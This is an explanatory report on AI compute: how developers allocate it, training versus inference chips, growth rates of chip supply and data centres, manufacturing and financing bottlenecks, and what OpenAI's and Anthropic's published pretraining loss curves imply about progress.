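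Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, a split of roughly 60 to 40. These figures come from press reports of the company's year-end projections, and the second assumes that the entire cost of serving customers was compute. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to its filing for a stock-market listing. Most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

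In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented compute allocation as one of three measures of AI development that the public could follow. The company considers compute one of the easiest inputs to AI research to verify (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). In the week of 13–20 July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute, and research driven by AI systems used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These shares classify compute by purpose, so they don't show whether it went to a single large run or hundreds of small ones.

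R&D compute also includes a lot of text generation. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal for audited disclosures, counts evaluations, internal coding agents and the samples for reinforcement learning as "internal inference", where inference means running a trained model. Internal inference may be growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

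A developer that uses the same chips for research and for serving customers can move some capacity between the two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers mostly rent. When a cloud company hosts a developer's model for its own customers, the developer may not be able to switch those chips to research.

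#### Generating samples for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the trainer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing the attempts requires much less synchrony than pretraining does. An attempt at a maths problem doesn't depend on other attempts, so each group of GPUs that holds a copy of the model can work alone. It receives new parameters from time to time and returns only text, which is much smaller than gradients. The GPUs within a group still have to exchange data for every token if the model is split across them.

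Waiting for every attempt would also waste GPU time because attempts vary so much in length. If 99 out of 100 attempts take one minute and the last takes ten, and each has its own GPU, the GPUs are idle for about 90% of the time. Many systems therefore keep generating while the trainer works, so some attempts come from slightly outdated parameters.

This does less harm than the stale gradients of earlier asynchronous training. The trainer still computes each gradient from the current parameters, and only the text it learns from is old. It can partly correct for the text's age by giving each token a weight:

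weight = probability under the current model ÷ probability under the model that wrote it.

If the two models differ greatly, these weights become extreme and the correction unreliable, so developers limit how old a sample may be. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a technical report by the company Prime Intellect, describes training a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on samples generated by contributors' GPUs around the world. In the team's tests, training on samples up to four steps old worked as well as synchronous training. Developers can therefore generate samples on older chips, on spare capacity or at a distant site, and reserve their best-connected GPUs for training.

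### Training chips and inference chips

Peake divides inference into two phases with different needs. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, as training does. During decode, it writes the reply one token at a time, and memory speed is the limit. For each new token, the chip must read the active parameters and the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which it stores in a key-value (KV) cache.

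Memory bandwidth limits Llama 3 8B on one H100 to about 209 tokens per second for a single user. The model's parameters take up 16 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and the chip has to read them all for each token, which it can do about 209 times per second. Generating tokens at that rate uses about 0.3% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed.

When a chip serves many users together, it can read the parameters once per step for all of them, but each user has a separate KV cache. For this model, the cache takes up about 1.07 gigabytes per 8,192 tokens of context. The H100's memory has room for 59 users with contexts of that length, far fewer than the roughly 300 needed to use its arithmetic units fully. Generating one token for each of the 59 requires reading almost the entire memory, which takes 24 milliseconds. At that rate the chip reaches about 5% of its peak arithmetic speed, compared with the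 38–43% Meta achieved when training Llama 3 405B.

In speculative decoding, a faster method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, which makes better use of each read of the weights. Smaller number formats and attention designs that shrink the KV cache also help, so commercial systems can do considerably better than this example.

Agents need more memory because they keep a growing history as they work through long tasks. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that such long conversations now dominate production inference. Its benchmark has contexts of up to a million tokens, and more than 95% of prompt tokens are already cached from earlier turns. Caching saves most of the prefill arithmetic but requires a lot of storage. Even Llama 3 8B needs 17 gigabytes to cache a single context of 131,072 tokens, more than its parameters take up.

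#### Specialised designs

Chip makers have taken different approaches to the two phases:

- **Groq** keeps parameters in memory on the chip itself. Its first-generation chip had only 230 megabytes of it but could read it at 80 terabytes per second, 24 times the speed of an H100's HBM. Nvidia took over much of Groq's team in a $20 billion deal.
- **Cerebras** makes one enormous chip from a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. OpenAI uses its systems for inference.
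- **Rubin CPX**, an Nvidia design for prefill, uses cheaper graphics memory instead of HBM, because prefill depends mainly on arithmetic. Other GPUs handle the decode phase.

Designs that depend on small, fast memory suit decode much better than training. Stored as 8-bit numbers, the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model fit on 35 of Groq's first chips, but the model's training state would need more than 550.

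General-purpose accelerators are still used both to train models and to generate text. Peake notes that Anthropic runs Claude on over a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, although their name suggests training. A general-purpose chip may generate text less efficiently than a specialised one, but its owner can use it for training when customer demand is low.

#### Inference capacity and compute grow at different rates

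Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* introduced Epoch AI's index for running models, which includes memory and links. Li then combined the index with chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026). Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Each unit of 8-bit compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

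Faster memory alone probably doesn't explain this. From the H100 to Nvidia's GB300, 8-bit arithmetic speed grew 2.5-fold and memory bandwidth 2.4-fold, so the balance between them barely changed. Memory capacity, however, grew 3.6-fold, and the scale-up domain grew from 8 GPUs to 72. More memory lets a chip serve more users each time it reads the parameters, and a larger domain can hold larger expert groups. The 4.6-fold growth is an estimate of what the chips could do on one kind of workload, not a count of the tokens they produced.

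### Models on consumer hardware

Decode is also why a gaming card can run a language model surprisingly well. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory and reads it at about 1.8 terabytes per second. For a single user, it could generate up to 112 tokens per second with Llama 3 8B, more than half the H100's limit, at a small fraction of the price. The H100's main advantages, more memory and fast links to other chips, matter more for serving many users or training large models.

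The best models that fit on such a card trail the frontier by less than a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). In the underlying analysis, from August 2025, Epoch AI estimated a gap of 6 to 12 months for a single high-end gaming GPU. It cautioned that the real gap may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

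A newer estimate covers models of any size that are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that these models had trailed the closed frontier by four months since January. For hacking and other cyber skills, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in October. Consumer models have to be both open-weight and small, so they can't be closer to the frontier than the best open-weight models.

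The two groups now differ sharply in size. At 4 bits per parameter, Google's Gemma 4 26B takes up about 13 gigabytes and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B about 18, so either fits on an RTX 5090. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 1.4 terabytes and need 44 of the cards. The four-month figure is therefore little help in judging what people can run at home, and the 2025 estimate may now be too high or too low.

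### The hardware lottery

Current chips have partly shaped the models that run well on them. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out the essential training method by the 1980s, but the processors of the time were poorly suited to it. Neural networks became popular around 2012, when researchers began training them on GPUs designed for video games.

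In 2012, a Google team trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. A year later, a Stanford-led team trained a network of similar size on three GPU servers.

Hooker worries that specialisation makes the next such change harder. A new chip takes years to develop and costs tens of millions of dollars, so companies build chips for methods that already work. An unfamiliar model design then runs slowly, produces weak results and attracts little investment. She points to capsule networks, a kind of image model whose operations ran badly on accelerators built for ordinary matrix multiplication.

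Tao and colleagues provide a formula that separates a design's merit from its fit with the hardware. To reach the same quality,

GPU-hours of new design ÷ GPU-hours of old = (FLOP of new ÷ FLOP of old) × (speed of old ÷ speed of new).

A design that needs half the arithmetic but runs at half the speed saves nothing. In Hooker's terms, it has lost the lottery.

Mixture-of-experts models suggest that a good idea can overcome a poor fit with existing software. On Ai2's earlier software, built for dense models, adding experts slowed training even though the arithmetic per token barely changed. After a redesign, the models kept most of a dense model's speed on the same GPUs. The potential savings in arithmetic were large enough to justify the engineering work, and most leading open-weight models now use experts. But this form of sparsity still suits the chips, because each expert is an ordinary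 block of matrices. Removing individual parameters at random positions also saves arithmetic in theory, but it gives little speedup on GPUs.

Researchers similarly adapted state-space models to the hardware instead of abandoning them. These models replace attention with a running summary of the text, so they don't need a growing KV cache. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024) reformulated one of them, Mamba, to rely on matrix multiplication and made its core layer two to eight times as fast.

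Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), published before Hooker's, argues that general methods able to exploit growing amounts of computation win in the long run. On that view, a good fit with parallel hardware is a strength rather than luck, because any method has to run on something. This is a reasonable answer for methods that no affordable chip could speed up, but it is weaker for those that only needed a different chip, since chip designers can also respond to demand, as the new designs for decode show. Researchers can measure how much arithmetic a neglected method needs, but not how fast it would run on a chip that nobody has built.

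## How fast the supply of accelerators grows

Since 2024, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster, by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020. The two trends can't both continue indefinitely, because a single run would eventually need every new chip.

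| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | Since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | Since mid-2024 | 2.3× | 10 months |
| Compute of frontier training runs | Since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

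All five figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and some of them share the same data, so they don't confirm one another.

### New sales and total stock

Chip makers rarely publish how many chips they sell. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales from its reported revenue, which it divides among chip types using comments in earnings reports and then converts into chip counts using estimated prices. Nvidia's compute revenue rose from $38.9 billion in fiscal year 2024 to $102.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. Most of the 90% intervals for individual chip types span a factor of about two. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures. A constant percentage error would not affect the estimated growth rate, but a wrong price for a new generation of chips would.

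The growth rate also depends on the period. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived in large numbers. An earlier fit by Epoch AI, which included that surge, estimated growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Some evidence suggests that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI did not find this statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, then doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI reported in November.

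The total stock of chips grows at a different rate from new sales. Epoch AI estimates that makers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a figure of more than 15 million in January 2026, when data for the last quarter were incomplete. Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies sales of about 13.5 million H100-equivalents that year, and that newly installed compute was 2.7 times that of 2024. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, to about 34 million, the stock will reach 54 million, or 2.7 times its level a year earlier. If sales grow 2.5-fold again in 2027, the stock will grow 2.6-fold, so its growth rate gradually approaches that of sales.

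These totals count all chips delivered, including those not yet in service. Epoch AI assumes that a chip takes about three months to enter service. It also doesn't subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference while the stock is growing so fast.

### What a dollar buys

Supply grows when buyers spend more and when each dollar buys more computing power. To measure the second effect, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all chips sold in each quarter by the amount buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance means peak operations per second multiplied by the bit width of the number format, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. In a fit over 12 quarters, performance per dollar grew 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

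Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell chips replaced the H100. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar. That is an improvement of about 49% a year over nine years, similar to the recent average.

Epoch AI's quarterly spending figures, added up by year, show how much each effect contributed.

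| Year | Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× |

Most of the growth in 2024 came from higher spending, while better chips contributed more in 2025. The 2024 increase is slightly overstated because the data for several makers begin only that year. But the difference between the two years is large enough to suggest that growth would have slowed sharply in 2025 without Blackwell, and that it will depend heavily over the next few years on how quickly Rubin reaches customers.

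The prices cover the chips alone, without servers, networks or buildings. They also favour chips that companies make for themselves. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's selling prices, which include a large profit margin, but for Google and Amazon it uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. This is partly why Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 2.5 times the performance per dollar of a GB300, though an outside customer would pay more for the TPU.

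### More chips, better chips and longer runs

A training run can use more compute by using more chips, using faster chips or running for longer. Epoch AI lists these three sources but doesn't give a current figure for each. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) analysed clusters built since 2019 and found that the computing performance of the leading ones grew about 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year.

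If training compute grew fivefold a year, a factor of about two is left to be explained by longer runs and everything else. Longer runs can't account for all of it, because doubling every year for five years would turn a two-week run into one of more than 14 months. Some of the remaining growth probably came from shorter number formats, and some from frontier developers expanding their clusters faster than the average leading owner.

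Comparing two large runs also suggests that the length of a run has recently mattered less than the size of the cluster. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 5×10^26 FLOP, or 13 times the compute of Llama 3 405B. Early that year, the company's Colossus 1 data centre had the computing capacity of about 200,000 H100s. At 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s per H100-equivalent, the run would have taken 72 days on the whole site, compared with 67 days for Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. Nearly all the increase in compute would then have come from using 12 times as much hardware. The calculation is rough because the speed is assumed and outsiders' estimates of training compute are open to dispute.

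The share of growth that comes from more chips rather than better ones has also shifted. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 1.03 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2025, slightly fewer than the 1.07 million of a year earlier, but with 2.9 times the combined computing power. The gain per chip overstates the technical progress, because each Blackwell GPU contains two large pieces of silicon, compared with one in the H100. Broadcom's recent increase came mainly from volume, as it shipped 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and each was about 20% more powerful on average.

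Developers can only make training runs so much longer. A year-long run ties up hardware that becomes outdated in the meantime, and a competitor who starts six months later can use faster chips and newer methods.

### Memory and links grow more slowly than arithmetic

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, which has grown faster than everything else on the chip. The table compares Nvidia's H100 (2022) with its Rubin GPU (2026). It uses Rubin's current specifications, which include the autumn cuts to memory and NVLink bandwidth and the slightly faster scale-out network.

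| Property of one GPU | Growth from H100 to Rubin | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic speed | 8.8× | 1.72× |
| Memory bandwidth | 5.7× | 1.55× |
| Scale-out network speed | 4.5× | 1.46× |
| Memory capacity (80 to 288 gigabytes) | 3.6× | 1.38× |
| NVLink speed | 3.3× | 1.35× |

At these rates, memory per unit of 8-bit arithmetic halves about every three years. Memory grew almost as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, which grew only 1.41-fold a year. Growth measured in H100-equivalents therefore overstates the gain for developers who train in 16-bit numbers or whose models spend much of their time moving data.

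### When the largest runs outgrow supply

If the largest run grows fivefold a year and new supply grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of new supply doubles every year. Its share of the total stock doubles too, once the stock is growing at the same rate as sales.

In mid-2025, the world had roughly 13 million H100-equivalents, so a training run on 200,000 of them used about 1.5% of the world's AI chips. If runs still lasted ten weeks, the share would reach 12% in 2028, 48% in 2030 and nearly 100% in 2031. No developer could get that many chips, so the limit would come earlier. A developer with a tenth of the world's stock would need all of it for a single run by about the spring of 2028, leaving no chips for customers or experiments.

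The size of individual sites could become a limit even sooner. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest known AI data centre, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 4.7×10^27 FLOP in three months. If the trend continues from Grok 4, a training run in December 2026 would need about that much compute, so the largest site would be only just big enough.

Epoch AI's data suggest that this won't remain true. The record size of a single site grew 3.3-fold a year, but that estimate rests on only ten observations. When the researchers varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, 90% of the resulting rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1. They expect no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when growth should return to trend. Meta's Hyperion would then reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, compared with about 5 million on the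 fitted line. A training run that kept to the fivefold trend would need about 2.4×10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027. Even Hyperion would need six months to complete it, or three months together with a second site of the same size.

Frontier developers can put off the conflict by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than total supply. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But even if a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, the share used by a training run that grows fivefold a year increases by a factor of 1.25 annually. The developer would have to cut back on other research or serve fewer customers.

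Shorter number formats and better utilisation could add compute without more chips, but mostly as one-off gains. Chip supply could also grow faster, but that looks unlikely while manufacturers can't meet current demand. The growth of the largest training runs is therefore the trend most likely to slow. If these runs used a constant share of the chip stock and didn't get longer, their compute would grow about 2.5 times a year, half the rate since 2020. AI progress could slow less, because better methods can also reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

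### What limits production

Chip manufacturing is the main limit on total accelerator supply in late 2026. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 report by CNAS, a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. The main bottleneck in the supply chain has changed several times.

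#### Packaging

An AI chip combines processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the leading designs, mounts both on a thin silicon layer with very dense wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between memory and processor. TSMC calls this process CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

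CoWoS capacity was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used nearly all of it. The shortage eased as TSMC expanded capacity during 2025, but it has returned. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026, as Wang reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026).

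Packaging lines are comparatively quick to expand. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. The 200K figure in the headline is monthly output and comes from market rumours rather than from TSMC.

#### Memory

HBM became the main bottleneck in 2025. The four designers used nearly all the world's supply in the second half of that year, and the three manufacturers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, are effectively sold out. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. In May, Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027.

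The four companies' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of component costs rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. One reason is that newer chips carry more memory. A B300 has about twice as much as an H200.

Rubin could let computing power grow faster than memory supply. A B300 has about 114 gigabytes of memory per H100-equivalent of computing power, while Rubin has about 33, so the same amount of memory could go into chips with 3.5 times the computing power. This would raise the supply figures more than it would help with work limited by memory, such as generating text for many users. Rubin also uses a newer type of HBM, which manufacturers must first produce in sufficient quantity.

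#### Processor dies

Advanced processor dies were easier to obtain in 2024 and 2025. AI chips used only about 12% of leading-edge capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so their designers could outbid makers of phones and PCs. Dies are becoming harder to obtain as AI chips, including Rubin, move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. By September 2026, TSMC's 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and CoWoS capacity was in short supply, according to Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026).

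The shortage persisted into December. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* lists optical components and circuit boards alongside wafers and packaging as limits on Broadcom's output. Increasing the supply of any one of these would raise output only until another became the limit. Much of this evidence comes from suppliers, who benefit from appearing to have more orders than they can fill. But Wei told reporters in June that customers wanted more than TSMC could supply, even though TSMC had reason to play the shortage down. The company was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

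### Power and construction time

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Developers who start one now can't use it before late 2028, so the projects already under way largely determine the size of the largest sites until then. Construction time limits the size of single sites more directly than it limits the number of chips sold, because chips can also go to many smaller sites.

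The largest sites have grown mainly by using more power. Their power capacity rose 2.3-fold a year and their computing capacity 3.3-fold, so more efficient chips account for a factor of about 1.4 a year. A B300 draws up to 1,400 watts, twice as much as an H100, but does 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic.

Power demand could soon become a problem. If the 34 million H100-equivalents projected for 2026 were all B300s, the chips alone would draw up to 19 gigawatts. A data centre typically needs about twice the power of its chips, so one year's sales would require nearly 40 gigawatts of new capacity. For comparison, AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. More efficient chips would lower the requirement, but if buildings and power connections fall behind, some of the chips counted in sales data will sit in storage.

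### Borrowing

Chip production and funding both limit how many accelerators developers can buy. In May 2026, The Information cited an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. The article, which introduced a panel of cloud company executives, described capital rather than compute as the primary bottleneck.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's expansion. The company announced a $50 billion investment in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since provided or committed nearly that much in loans:

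- **Computing systems.** A separate company borrows up to $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the loans. Broadcom guarantees much of the repayment on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.
- **Buildings.** Five projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the risk that Fluidstack will default.

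Broadcom guarantees the largest part of the TPU debt, which pays 5.75% interest. Another $4.5 billion doesn't have this guarantee and pays 8.5%. The guarantee saves at most the difference of 2.75 percentage points, or about $660 million a year on $24 billion, because part of the difference comes from investors in the guaranteed debt also being repaid first. Anthropic could probably have borrowed some of the money without the guarantee, but at a higher interest rate.

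This is good evidence that money isn't yet the main limit for the leading developers. It is weaker evidence for smaller companies, because few borrowers can match the growth of Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose to more than $47 billion by May 2026. The guarantees also expose Broadcom and Google to losses if demand for AI disappoints, and there is a limit to how many more loans they can support. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that even the largest cloud companies, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, were together on track to have capital spending above their cash from operations in the third quarter. If spending continues to grow faster than that cash, the supply of chips will depend increasingly on lenders' confidence in future AI revenue.

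## How much hardware growth contributes to AI progress

If growth in the compute used for the largest training runs slows to the rate at which chip supply grows, the effect on AI progress will depend on how much of that progress has come from compute.

The case for giving hardware most of the credit starts with scaling laws. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found in 2020 that a language model's loss falls smoothly as training compute grows:

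loss ∝ compute^−0.05

Increasing compute tenfold lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. These returns are poor but predictable, so developers could train a few small models, extrapolate the loss of a large one, and decide whether it was worth buying the chips.

### Forecasting AI from compute

If compute determines capability, a forecaster can predict when a capability will arrive by estimating how much compute it needs and when someone will be able to afford that much. The best-known attempt is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, which used "biological anchors" to estimate the compute needed. At the low end, a brain that performs about 10^15 operations per second performs roughly 10^24 in its first 30 years. At the high end, Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed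 about 10^41. She placed most of her probability between the two, on estimates of the data a brain-sized neural network would need. Combined with projections of chip prices, spending and algorithms, these gave a median date of about 2050 for AI that could transform the economy. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, a gain of 1.3 to 1.4 times a year. More recent estimates put the gain at about three times a year or more. Cotra's anchors are hard to test. Llama 3 405B used almost 40 times the low-end figure of 10^24 FLOP, but that rules out little because Cotra put most of the probability on higher figures.

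### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a lead author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, published the loss of Anthropic's models since the first Claude. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he thinks has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, adds that many of the models took far less and that outsiders have tended to overestimate the figure.

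A training run of 10^26 FLOP is only about 2.6 times as large as Llama 3 405B's and a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. At 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip, 200,000 H100-equivalents would finish it in about two weeks. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4's developer pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements other companies had made.

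Kaplan's disclosure sets an upper limit for most models but doesn't show how fast Anthropic's training runs have grown. A developer could increase its training compute ninefold, from 10^25 to 9×10^25 FLOP, and still stay below 10^26. Anthropic also has a stake in the argument, because it has argued since June that the threshold in California's and New York's frontier AI laws should be 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26.

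### OpenAI's loss record

Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Two weeks earlier, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) had reported the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model is the result of pretraining, before reinforcement learning and other later stages. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data.

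Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct token. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reached 0.761, or 47%, and an unreleased model reached 0.732, or 48%.

Cotra now works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors between four and ten, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

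#### Why a slowdown would be normal

Scaling laws predict that the loss curve should flatten. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by the same percentage each year, so each drop is smaller than the last. With fivefold annual growth and the 2020 exponent, the loss falls about 8% a year, so a loss of 0.90 would fall by 0.07 in the first year but only 0.05 in the fifth. The real curve should flatten even sooner, because no model can predict text perfectly, so the loss can't fall below some level above zero.

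Running the 2020 law backwards gives a rough estimate of the yearly growth in compute, or in algorithmic gains worth the same amount, that corresponds to each decline. The estimate is only about 1.6 times a year for the slow decline before 2026 and roughly 50 times a year for the decline since then. Both figures are uncertain because the law's exponent comes from other text and much older models. But the low figure is as odd as the high one, given that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

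gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that fits both. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it produced a model, code-named Spud, that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research bearing fruit at once. By then the company had built up enough hardware for several larger runs in quick succession. The pseudonymous author doesn't claim to have proved this but considers it the default explanation, which other hypotheses have to beat. If it is right, the steep part of the curve combines a backlog of research with a backlog of hardware, and is a poor guide to how fast either will advance from now on.

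Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He cautions that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which matters because the loss per token depends on how much text each token covers. He also mentions the researcher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, but doubts it. Raschka would have preferred a plot of loss against training compute instead of dates. Without the compute figures, outsiders can't work out how much of the decline in loss came from larger runs.

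#### Anthropic's curve bends less

Anthropic measured loss on different data, so only the trends are comparable. The loss of its models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. An internal model from November 2026 reached 0.225, which implies a decline of 0.043 a year since April, about twice the earlier rate. Part of this speedup may come from how the models are dated, because the older models are plotted at their release dates and the internal model is plotted before any release.

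Techkoll reports that METR also sees a speed-up in Anthropic's data, but a less clear one than in OpenAI's, and thinks the difference may partly reflect how flat OpenAI's curve was before 2026. A sevenfold acceleration at one company is therefore weak evidence that the whole field sped up as much.

### Similar loss, different capability

Kaplan objects to using loss as a measure of progress mainly because it misses what happens after pretraining. The table shows figures that 机器之心 took from his charts. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score.

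| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points lower than o3. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning. Comparisons between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are less reliable, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

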